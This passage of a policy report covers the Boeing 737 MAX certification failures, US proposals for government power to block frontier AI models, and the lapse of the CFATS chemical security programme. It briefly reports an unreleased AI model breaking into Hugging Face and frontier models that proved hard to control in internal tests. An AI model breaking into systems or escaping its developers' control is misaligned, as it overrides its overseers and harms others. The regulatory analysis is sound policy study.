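Boeing also didn't have to certify the MAX from scratch. The FAA had certified the first 737 in 1967, and for a new version it re-examines only the parts that have changed and the areas those changes affect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA had followed this rule, but that the rule dealt poorly with changes that interact with each other or with the crew.

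### How MCAS grew

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and in some steep, fast turns they made the aircraft handle in a way that might have broken FAA rules. To fix this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

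In the original design, one activation of MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing classified an unwanted activation as a "major" failure, meaning it might add to the crew's work or make the aircraft harder to control. Only the two worse categories, "hazardous" and "catastrophic", required a detailed study of which faults could cause the failure. The "major" rating therefore allowed Boeing to make MCAS depend on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, without comparing its readings with those of the other.

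That rating assumed that pilots would react properly within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, found references to this result in at least six internal Boeing documents. The staff found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about it, though Boeing was not legally required to.

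In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative accepted the plan.

Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a version of MCAS that worked at low speeds and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times the old limit. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so the time for one full activation rose from about two seconds to nine:

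0.6 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 2.2 seconds; 2.5 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 9.3 seconds

A pilot who reacted slowly would now find the aircraft much further out of balance. But Boeing considered high speed the critical case and did not update its safety assessment. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the software versions that followed the change. In its simulator tests for the assessment, Boeing had never moved the stabiliser the full 2.5 degrees or given MCAS a false sensor reading. A false reading would also have set off several distracting alarms.

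A separate Boeing analysis considered sensor failures, but only the worst combination, in which one sensor failed and the other gave a false reading. Boeing judged this too improbable to require a redesign. Once the aircraft had MCAS, a single false reading, which was far more likely than the combination, could endanger it. Boeing did not redo the analysis because it believed it had already covered the worst case.

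Hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that MCAS had become more powerful. The House staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

One more chance to catch the problem came after a test flight that June, when an authorised representative raised concerns about false sensor readings and an engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activations were a safety issue. If a pilot corrected the stabiliser with the electric switches, MCAS could activate again five seconds later. Boeing reasoned that several activations were no worse than one, because the pilot would fully correct each one. The representative's colleagues dismissed the concerns, and the representative did not pass them to the FAA, which certified the aircraft in March 2017.

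### Two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a mechanic in Bali fitted a Lion Air MAX with a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor that was misaligned by about 21 degrees. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, cut the electric power to the stabiliser. They had taken more than three minutes to recognise the problem. After landing, the captain reported several warnings but not that the crew had needed to cut the power.

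A different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta the next morning. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Near the end, the pilots were pulling on the controls with a force of about 100 pounds, although the maximum FAA rules allow an aircraft to require is 75.

The alert meant to show when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. Boeing had known this since August 2017, and an authorised representative had agreed that the repair could wait until 2020.

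The FAA responded to the crash by ordering airlines to add instructions for dealing with a runaway stabiliser. It estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. The crew had cut power to the stabiliser, as instructed, but could not regain control by hand. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to Flightradar24.

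Investigators disagree about how much other factors contributed. Indonesia's final report listed nine factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives the probable cause as repeated MCAS commands triggered by a false sensor reading. The NTSB (2022) objected that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to human performance. Better maintenance or flying might have prevented either crash. But Boeing's safety case depended on ordinary crews quickly handling a failure of software that Boeing had left out of their manual.

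### Why the FAA missed it

Delegation was part of the problem. The FAA at first let Boeing's representatives accept about 40% of the certification plans, and later let them accept more. It also handed over responsibility for safety documents on MCAS that it had originally kept for itself. At least four representatives knew about the test pilot's ten-second reaction, and the House staff found no sign that any of them told the FAA.

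The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer MCAS. But it found that Boeing's certification documents would not have shown FAA engineers how the system worked. Descriptions of MCAS were scattered across several documents, some of which Boeing had never updated. Having the FAA review the same documents would not have solved that. Its engineers would have had to question Boeing's assumptions and ask for tests.

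Commercial pressure helps explain why Boeing played MCAS down. Airbus was selling a more efficient competitor, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 and had options on 191 more, so the training could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who replied said they perceived undue pressure.

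Government reviewers would not have depended on Boeing for their pay, but Boeing could still have influenced them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing.

The late change to MCAS probably contributed most to the crashes. Reliance on one sensor was a weakness from the start, but on both flights the trouble began within minutes of take-off, in conditions where the original high-speed version would probably not have activated. A rule requiring Boeing to repeat the safety assessment after the change would have given its engineers a reason to test the new limit.

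The FAA also had too few experts to notice what was missing. Its office overseeing Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500. This left the FAA with two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the work.

Defenders of delegation argue that no agency could easily replace 1,500 specialists. The FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, told senators in 2019 that doing all the work internally would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Most aviation authorities delegate, and the manufacturer's engineers usually know the design best. At the time of the review, airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and one passenger had been killed on US airlines in more than a decade.

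That record is hard to reconcile with the view that delegation is reckless, though it doesn't prove that delegation made flying safe, since much else improved too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays properly involved, but the FAA did not stay properly involved in certifying MCAS.

Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the MAX had complied with the regulations. If so, the regulations were not enough to make it safe. Similarly, an AI developer might pass the compliance audits in Illinois's AI law even though its models are unsafe.

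### Reform, and a missing set of bolts

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Several of its provisions respond directly to MCAS. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot. Except for routine tasks, the FAA may not delegate a finding on a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will behave. It must also approve newly chosen representatives, and it can fine companies that interfere with their work.

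The representatives still work for Boeing, however. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the act reported that Boeing had reorganised the representatives' management, which made retaliation against them harder. Managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

By then the MAX had also had a manufacturing failure. On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair and closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. The approved design was sound, but Boeing had not built the aircraft to match it, so a stricter design review would not have helped. The FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month and sent more inspectors to the factory.

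The FAA took back from Boeing the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019, and for 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, with the company and the FAA taking alternate weeks. In October it raised the MAX production limit to 42 aircraft a month. Boeing kept its wider authority to act for the FAA throughout, and the FAA renewed it for three years from June 2025. Alternating weeks also lets the FAA compare the defects its own inspectors find with those that Boeing's representatives find.

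### Lessons for an "FAA for AI"

Some proposals for AI would create a regulator modelled on the FAA. Such a regulator would need a rule for when a modified model requires a new assessment. The test in the state AI laws is whether a model is "substantially modified", but the size of a change is a poor guide to its danger. Boeing, for example, made MCAS much more dangerous by adding low-speed values to a table in the software.

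A better test would be whether the change undermines an assumption in the earlier assessment. Suppose a developer judges a model safe because an employee must approve every command it runs on the company's computers. If the developer later removes that step, it should have to repeat the assessment, even though the model has not changed. This would work only if each assessment listed its assumptions and the regulator helped decide whether a change affected them. Boeing largely made that judgement itself when it presented MCAS as an extension of an existing system.

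A regulator would probably have to use some of a developer's own staff, because they understand its models best, as Boeing's engineers understood the MAX. But Boeing's representatives generally had to try to resolve a problem inside the company before they took it to the FAA. OpenAI's limits on Apollo Research's conversations with OpenAI employees have a similar weakness. Anyone who evaluates a model on the government's behalf should be able to contact the regulator directly and be required to report a result like the ten-second test. Managers whose product is under review should not set the evaluator's pay.

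The regulator must also be able to check some of the work itself. It could not repeat every test, but it could choose the newest and most dangerous features and rerun the tests that the safety case most depends on. The FAA missed the incomplete analysis of the 737 MAX even though it had decades of engineering standards to help it recognise one. An AI regulator would have far fewer settled standards to rely on, because developers and outside experts still disagree about which tests would show that a frontier model is safe.

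## US proposals for government power to block AI models

No American statute yet lets an official block an AI model because it could cause a catastrophe. In June 2026 the Commerce Department in effect blocked two models for 18 days by requiring an export licence for them. Several bills and company plans would create a power specifically for blocking dangerous models. They differ in what triggers a review, who evaluates the model, who decides, what standard applies, how long a block lasts and how the developer can appeal.

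### The export order on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a notice that a particular company needs a licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic had to obtain one before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign.

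The government did not publish the order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026). Anthropic said it had received no specific details of the security concern (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026). Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the order stemmed from concerns among Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency (NSA) that users could get around the models' safeguards.

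Two weeks later, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 because "appropriate safeguards" were in place, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes him citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risks that the models would reach the wrong people. Neither phrase gives other developers a standard to meet. The letter also placed no legal limit on American users, who could have misused the models as easily as foreigners. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW.

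### Federal testing with no pass mark

Ten days before the export letter, President Trump signed an executive order that relies on developers' cooperation. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs the NSA's director to use classified tests of cyberattack ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access before they send the model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The order sets no consequences for a developer that declines or whose model does badly. By its own terms, this part of the order does not authorise mandatory licences for new models, but the export letter rested on other legal powers.

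Trump had been due to sign an earlier version on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Mitchell describes the earlier version as broader, whereas Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls it nearly identical. The signed order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary system. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre had already announced early-access agreements with some developers in May, according to the consultancy EY.

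The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of September 2025 would bar developers from releasing a covered model unless they take part in Energy Department testing. The department would run classified tests, try to defeat each model's safeguards with at least the skill it expects of real attackers, and give the developer a report on the risks. The Senate text sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperates fully could release a model even if it did badly on every test.

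The sponsors wanted evidence before Congress created a permanent system. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend such a system to Congress, including any licensing rules, and draw up options as drastic as nationalisation. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and had not become law by December 2026.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. It repeats much of what is in the state laws and adds licensed evaluators and a government power to stop a model, both of which the state laws lack.

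The bill would require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. These incidents include any theft of model weights and any loss of control of a model, even if no one is hurt, so the bill would cover weight thefts that none of the three state laws cover. Large developers would also need a safety framework and a yearly compliance audit. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

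Developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge, at least once every six months, whether their safeguards are adequate. To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its proposed tests, its staff's qualifications and a plan for keeping up with the technology. It would send each full report to the company and the government at the same time. This would prevent the company from editing the government's copy, which Illinois allows developers to do.

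An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. IVOs would therefore have a reason to report problems, unlike the auditors in Gujarat. But the bill would also protect IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those over wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

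The IVO's standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is hard to apply. A one-in-10,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people amounts to 100 expected deaths, and a developer could argue that its model will save more lives than that through medical research. Nobody can estimate either number well, and the people who benefit may not be those who would die.

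The Secretary of Commerce could stop a model through these steps:

1. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.
2. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless there is no time.
3. A provisional order then takes effect for up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, where the Secretary must show adequate evidence and rule within 30 days of the request.
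4. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.
5. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Violating an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

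### Anthropic's three proposals

Anthropic's June 2026 framework limited an agency to a few grounds for action and listed further protections for developers that legislators could add. They could require the agency to ask a court for every remedy, or let it impose a temporary remedy in an emergency that would end if a court did not uphold it. They could also require it to treat equally capable models alike. In his essay that month, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted the government to be able to reverse releases as well as block them.

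In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

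Anthropic's chief executive then asked for much more. On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation, which InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarises:

- companies assess the risks of training and using models internally as well as releasing them;
- government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models;
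- evaluators work inside the companies with the access of employees;
- a company waits 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones;
- the government can block training or deployment when a model's abilities pass set limits and its safeguards have not kept up.

According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, the last of these resembles the checkpoints Amodei had earlier described, where a developer must show evidence of specific safety properties before going further.

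In early December, the plan was an outline rather than a bill. Anthropic has begun to follow parts of it voluntarily, but its trial waiting period is only 14 days. The company also moved the start of its next large training run from November to January to improve security and alignment. InfoCom puts that delay at six weeks or more.

The table compares the main designs. The October bill is missing because too few of its terms are public.

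| Design | What triggers a review | Who evaluates | Who decides | Standard for a block | Length and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export letter | Officials' concern about a model | Government reviewers | Commerce Secretary | None published | 18 days; the company could apply for a licence |
| Executive order | A developer volunteers | NSA and other agencies | The developer | None, as the order gives no power to block | Not applicable |
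| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Training above the threshold | Energy Department | The ban is automatic for developers that do not take part | Taking part and supplying information | Until the developer complies; no special appeal |
| Anthropic, June | A missing report, a poor evaluation or a bad finding | An outside evaluator | An agency, or a court at its request | Includes a significant risk of catastrophe | Until the developer corrects the problem; fast court review |
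| FRONTIER Act | A referral, or the Secretary's own concern | A licensed IVO | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90, renewable; a hearing, then a court |
| Amodei, November | Training, internal use or release | Agencies or licensed testers | The government | Abilities past a limit without matching safeguards | Until safeguards catch up; appeal route not yet drafted |

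### A bad finding two weeks before release

Suppose a very large developer plans to release a model on day 14. On day 0, its testers find that the model, even with its safeguards on, can guide someone with basic training through making a dangerous virus. Managers think a software filter will solve most of the problem and want to keep the release date.

Under the executive order, the government might never learn of this finding. The NSA tests models for cyberattack capabilities, so a model that is poor at hacking would not be covered. Even if the model were covered and the company had volunteered it, officials could have spent weeks testing its hacking ability rather than looking for this danger. An agency that did learn of the finding could ask the company to wait, or use export controls again.

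The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require the company to hand over the result only if the Energy Department asked for it. If the company refused, it could not lawfully release the model and would owe at least $1 million a day. If it complied, it could release the model on day 14. The bill does not specify whether "participating" means waiting for the testers to finish. The department might argue that the company must wait, but even then the company could release the model once the tests ended, regardless of the results.

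Under the FRONTIER Act, the outcome depends first on whether the company's IVO learns of the result. The result is not a reportable incident, because nothing has happened yet, and the developer has to give the IVO information only on request. If the IVO sees the result on day 2 and concludes that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary by day 5. If the Secretary then gives the company four days to respond, a provisional order could stop the release on day 9.

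That order could last until day 54. A final order issued on that day would run until day 144, which is 130 days after the planned release, and the Secretary could then renew it. Before the final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the block. The company's quickest way to end the block would be to fix the model and ask the Secretary to lift the order. The Secretary would have to answer within 14 days.

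If the IVO thinks the safeguards are inadequate but the risk is not imminent, it would have until day 9 to send a report to the company and the government. The company would have until day 16 to reply, and the IVO until day 23 to comment on that reply. The release could go ahead on day 14, before either of those last two deadlines. The bill does not itself forbid a company from releasing a model whose safeguards its IVO considers inadequate, though the Commerce Department could write rules that require corrective action in some circumstances.

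### What counts as imminent

The scope of the government's power under the FRONTIER Act therefore depends mostly on how "imminent" is interpreted. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a possibility of harm. On a literal reading, the risk is present as soon as a dangerous model is available, even if an attacker would need a year to make a virus. A cautious Secretary or a sceptical judge might instead expect evidence that someone is about to attack, and such evidence would rarely exist before a release.

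The narrow reading would make the power nearly useless for biological risks, where preparation takes months and there may be no warning. It would also have worked poorly for the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA forecast further crashes over the life of the fleet, but the second crash came within five months of the first. Congress could remove the doubt by defining the term to include any model whose release would create a catastrophic risk that its safeguards do not adequately control.

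Other bills avoid the question of how officials should judge a particular model. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown once a system has caused certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This standard is much clearer, but it applies only after the damage is done. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a ban on releasing superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. During the pause, no official would have to judge individual models. But one of the bill's criteria for superintelligence is the ability to speed up AI research, and Anthropic already reports that its models do this.

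### Models that stay inside the company

A rule that covers only release misses the dangers a model poses before customers get it. The model that broke into Hugging Face, for example, had not been released. Axios reported on November 24 that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, that these have been hard to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe they can be safely released. Some staff have discussed keeping future models for internal use only. A ban on release would make that option more attractive, but the company could still use the model to do research and build its successor, and someone could still steal it.

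The proposals reach internal use to different degrees:

- The executive order lets developers offer models that are still under development for review, but only if they choose to.
- The Hawley-Blumenthal bill applies once a developer starts a large training run, so the Energy Department could demand information about an internal model. Its ban, however, covers only access "outside the custody of the developer".
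- Anthropic's June framework requires public reports to cover internal models that are substantially riskier than those on sale. Its remedies concern deployment, and it is unclear whether they would reach a model that only employees use.
- The FRONTIER Act has IVOs assess internal use and lets the Secretary suspend development or internal use as well as release.
- Amodei's November plan would cover training and internal use, and is the only one of these to add a waiting period before a model helps to build the next.

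The export letter also reached inside Anthropic, but only because some of its employees are foreign.

The waiting period could matter a good deal, because at OpenAI's recent pace of about three months between models, a company that had to wait 90 days could use each model for research only when the next was nearly ready. The rule would be hard to enforce, since violations would leave no sign outside the company's own computer systems. Evaluators with access to those systems could check for violations, which is one reason the parts of Amodei's plan belong together.

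The FRONTIER Act has a similar difficulty. It would give the Secretary broad power over the internal use of models, but the Secretary would first have to learn that a model exists and what it can do. By default, large developers would send summaries of internal risks every three months, which is about as long as a model stays the newest.

### Finding enough evaluators

The duty to hire an IVO would begin one year after the Commerce Department first licensed one that could take on a client. This works like a sunrise clause, so the duty would never begin if no organisation qualified. A strict independence test might exclude some of the few organisations with the right skills. The Secretary's emergency power has no such delay, so for at least the first year the Secretary would probably rely on tips, incident reports and the government's own experts when using it.

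The developer would also choose its IVO, which would repeat the main problem in Gujarat. As a partial remedy, similar to Gujarat's rechecks, the bill would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. Congress would receive a yearly report on whether there are enough IVOs and how independent they are.

In its June framework, Anthropic accepts that the field is immature and suggests that a government agency could eventually do the work. An agency would not need the companies' business, though it would have to compete with them for staff. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that required reports and tests would constrain a company determined to game them. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate policy of its own. An evaluator who can inspect only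 the documents a company prepares for the law may miss what the company does.

### Political misuse and regulatory capture

The June export letter is the strongest argument for limiting the government's power to block AI models. One official stopped a company's best products without publishing a reason. The danger may have been real, but outsiders could not tell whether the decision was sound or political.

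The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to publish final orders, with some redactions, and to send every order to Congress within three days. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. These protections are useful but weakest at the start of the process. The Secretary could issue a provisional order without a technical assessment and could appoint the hearing officer. The Secretary would have to consult the department's new head of AI security but would not have to follow that person's advice.

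The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to stop any other attempt. The bill might not have prevented the June letter, because Lutnick based it on national security and diversion. A future Secretary worried about catastrophic risk could cite those grounds instead and avoid the bill's procedure.

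Anthropic's June framework guards more firmly against misuse of the blocking power by preventing the agency from acting on its own view of the danger. But this means the government could do nothing about a risk that the company and its evaluator had both missed or played down, and the FAA's experience with Boeing suggests that this will sometimes happen. A reasonable compromise would be to let the agency act on its own evidence but require it to persuade a judge within a few days. The FRONTIER Act keeps most disputes out of court for up to 45 days, which is a long time for a company to lose sales of a model that may be the best on the market for only three months.

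Another objection is that the companies themselves would benefit. Axios reported in December that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) argues that new competitors would find it harder than big companies to pay for compliance and to shape the industry's standards.

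The cost argument is fairly weak against the FRONTIER Act, which requires IVOs only of companies that have spent $10 billion. It is stronger against waiting periods and limits on ability, because a rule that slows everyone equally could protect whoever is ahead. But Amodei also wants states to be able to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules. An industry seeking protection would usually oppose both. Anthropic's October bill sought to override some state laws, however, so lawmakers have reason to judge the company more by its legislative text than by its essays.

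Some safety advocates think the plan asks for too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) calls it a step in the right direction. But he believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian governments might keep developing AI. He would protect the American lead by tightening export controls on chips. Trump instead uses competition with China to argue for lighter rules, according to InfoCom.

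### Prospects in Congress

None of the bills had become law by early December 2026, and any not passed before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a possible floor vote in December. Trahan has since been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would require more incident reports and add audits of AI systems that help build new ones.

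The sponsors will probably disagree about state law. The July text would displace state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports, and the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says the single national standard would avoid a patchwork of state laws. Trahan's version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and Anthropic's position is closer to hers.

Democrats won both chambers in November, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. If they all supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. A veto by Trump, who opposes binding AI rules, would be harder to overcome. Overriding it takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks that incident reporting, whistleblower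 protection and perhaps kill switches could attract majorities that large. He expects a stronger bill to fall short unless Congress weakens it considerably. Congress could also attach AI rules to must-pass legislation, which is harder for a president to veto.

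## Safety laws that expired or came up for renewal

Some American safety laws contain sunset clauses, so they expire unless Congress renews them. Supporters expect the deadline to make legislators check whether a law works before renewing it. The record is mixed. Congress let a chemical security programme expire even though nearly every member of the House had voted to keep it. It has also extended a cybersecurity law three times without changing any of its rules.

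### How chemical security rules ended

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2007 to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or releasing them on site. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026) explains how the program worked. Companies that held more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals had to report that they held it. By 2023 the government had classed about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk. Each wrote a security plan to meet 18 standards on matters such as fences, access and computer security. Inspectors from a DHS agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), were supposed to visit every two years and could order a plant to fix the problems they found. Anyone with unescorted access to the dangerous areas had to pass a check against the government's terrorist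 watchlist, which companies cannot see.

The legal authority for the CFATS chemical security programme expired on July 28, 2023. Inspectors could no longer visit a plant unless its owner invited them, and they could not order repairs. Companies no longer had to report new stocks of chemicals, so CISA gradually lost track of where the chemicals were. Plants kept their fences and cameras, but the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) noted that owners could now stop paying people to monitor them.

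Four months later, Murray (2023), the head of CISA's chemical security work, estimated in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* what the agency was missing. Inspectors had been visiting about 160 sites a month and finding gaps at more than a third of them, which implies that more than 200 of the missed inspections would have found a gap. At least 200 more facilities had probably acquired chemicals that needed better protection, and plants had decided on access for about 36,000 people whom nobody had checked against the watchlist.

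Murray added that CISA would probably have found a known or suspected terrorist in those four months. The programme's own record suggests something closer to an even chance. DHS says it found 13 people on the watchlist among about 500,000 it checked. At that rate, the average number of matches among 36,000 people would be

36,000 × 13 ÷ 500,000 ≈ 0.94

and the chance of at least one would be 1 − *e*^−0.94, or about 61%. Counting by time gives a lower figure. Thirteen matches in the 91 months after the checks began in December 2015 works out at 0.57 for every four months, or a 43% chance of at least one. A match also doesn't mean that the person was planning an attack.

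CISA had weaker evidence that the whole programme worked than it had of what stopped after it expired. CISA's opinion piece *Can we Afford the Risk?* (2023), by the agency's head of infrastructure security, says that CFATS improved security at high-risk plants by an average of nearly 60%, but doesn't explain how this was measured. It also says that the programme's effectiveness was "not up for debate" and cites the House's 409–1 vote for a two-year renewal, which shows that the programme was popular but not that it had prevented anything.

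### One objection in the Senate

The House voted on July 25, 2023, two days before the authority ran out. On July 26, Senator Gary Peters asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips debate and works only if no senator objects. Dow, BASF, the US Chamber of Commerce and the main chemical trade associations all supported renewal. 3E, a chemical compliance firm, quoted the head of the distributors' association calling such agreement between industry and government "almost historic".

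Senator Rand Paul objected, for reasons given in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023). He argued that companies had guarded their plants before 2001 because their insurers required it, that compliance costs kept small firms out of the business, and that the Senate committee in charge had held no hearing on the programme since the last renewal. He also said that GAO had found much of the programme to duplicate others, which overstated the finding. In 2021 GAO compared CFATS with eight other federal programmes and found that six had some overlapping requirements for certain facilities. It also found facilities that possibly fell into gaps between the programmes.

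The complaint about hearings was fairer. Congress had already extended CFATS four times, and a sunset clause does little good if nobody examines the programme before the vote. But Paul was willing to let CFATS continue unexamined for two more years if the Senate attached his unrelated bill, which would have required checking every new proposal for duplication with existing programmes. Peters refused, saying that several committees had concerns about that bill, and Paul then blocked the renewal.

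An ordinary vote would have overcome the objection, but it would have taken days of Senate time. Senators were about to leave for more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*, and they did not hold a vote after they returned. By January 2024, the distributors' association was saying that Paul had shown little interest even in discussing the programme, ICIS's *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program* (2024) reported.

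### Chemical security in 2026

Congress has not renewed CFATS. CISA kept ChemLock, a voluntary programme that offered free advice and site assessments, but had stopped most of the assessments by 2026. CISA's chemical security staff fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later.

The staff cuts came with the federal job reductions of 2025. The lapse did not directly cause them, since CISA still had nearly all its staff 14 months after the authority expired, but it made the jobs easier to cut. The administration's proposed budget for 2026, as quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *Reader Comment* (2026), cited the programme's "sunsetting" as a reason to remove $40.0 million and 178 posts. If Congress revived the law, CISA would first have to rebuild the inspectorate.

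The companies and associations that GAO interviewed most regretted losing the watchlist checks. GAO recommended that CISA find a way for plants to voluntarily have their staff checked. DHS refused in August 2026, citing privacy, legal and resource problems.

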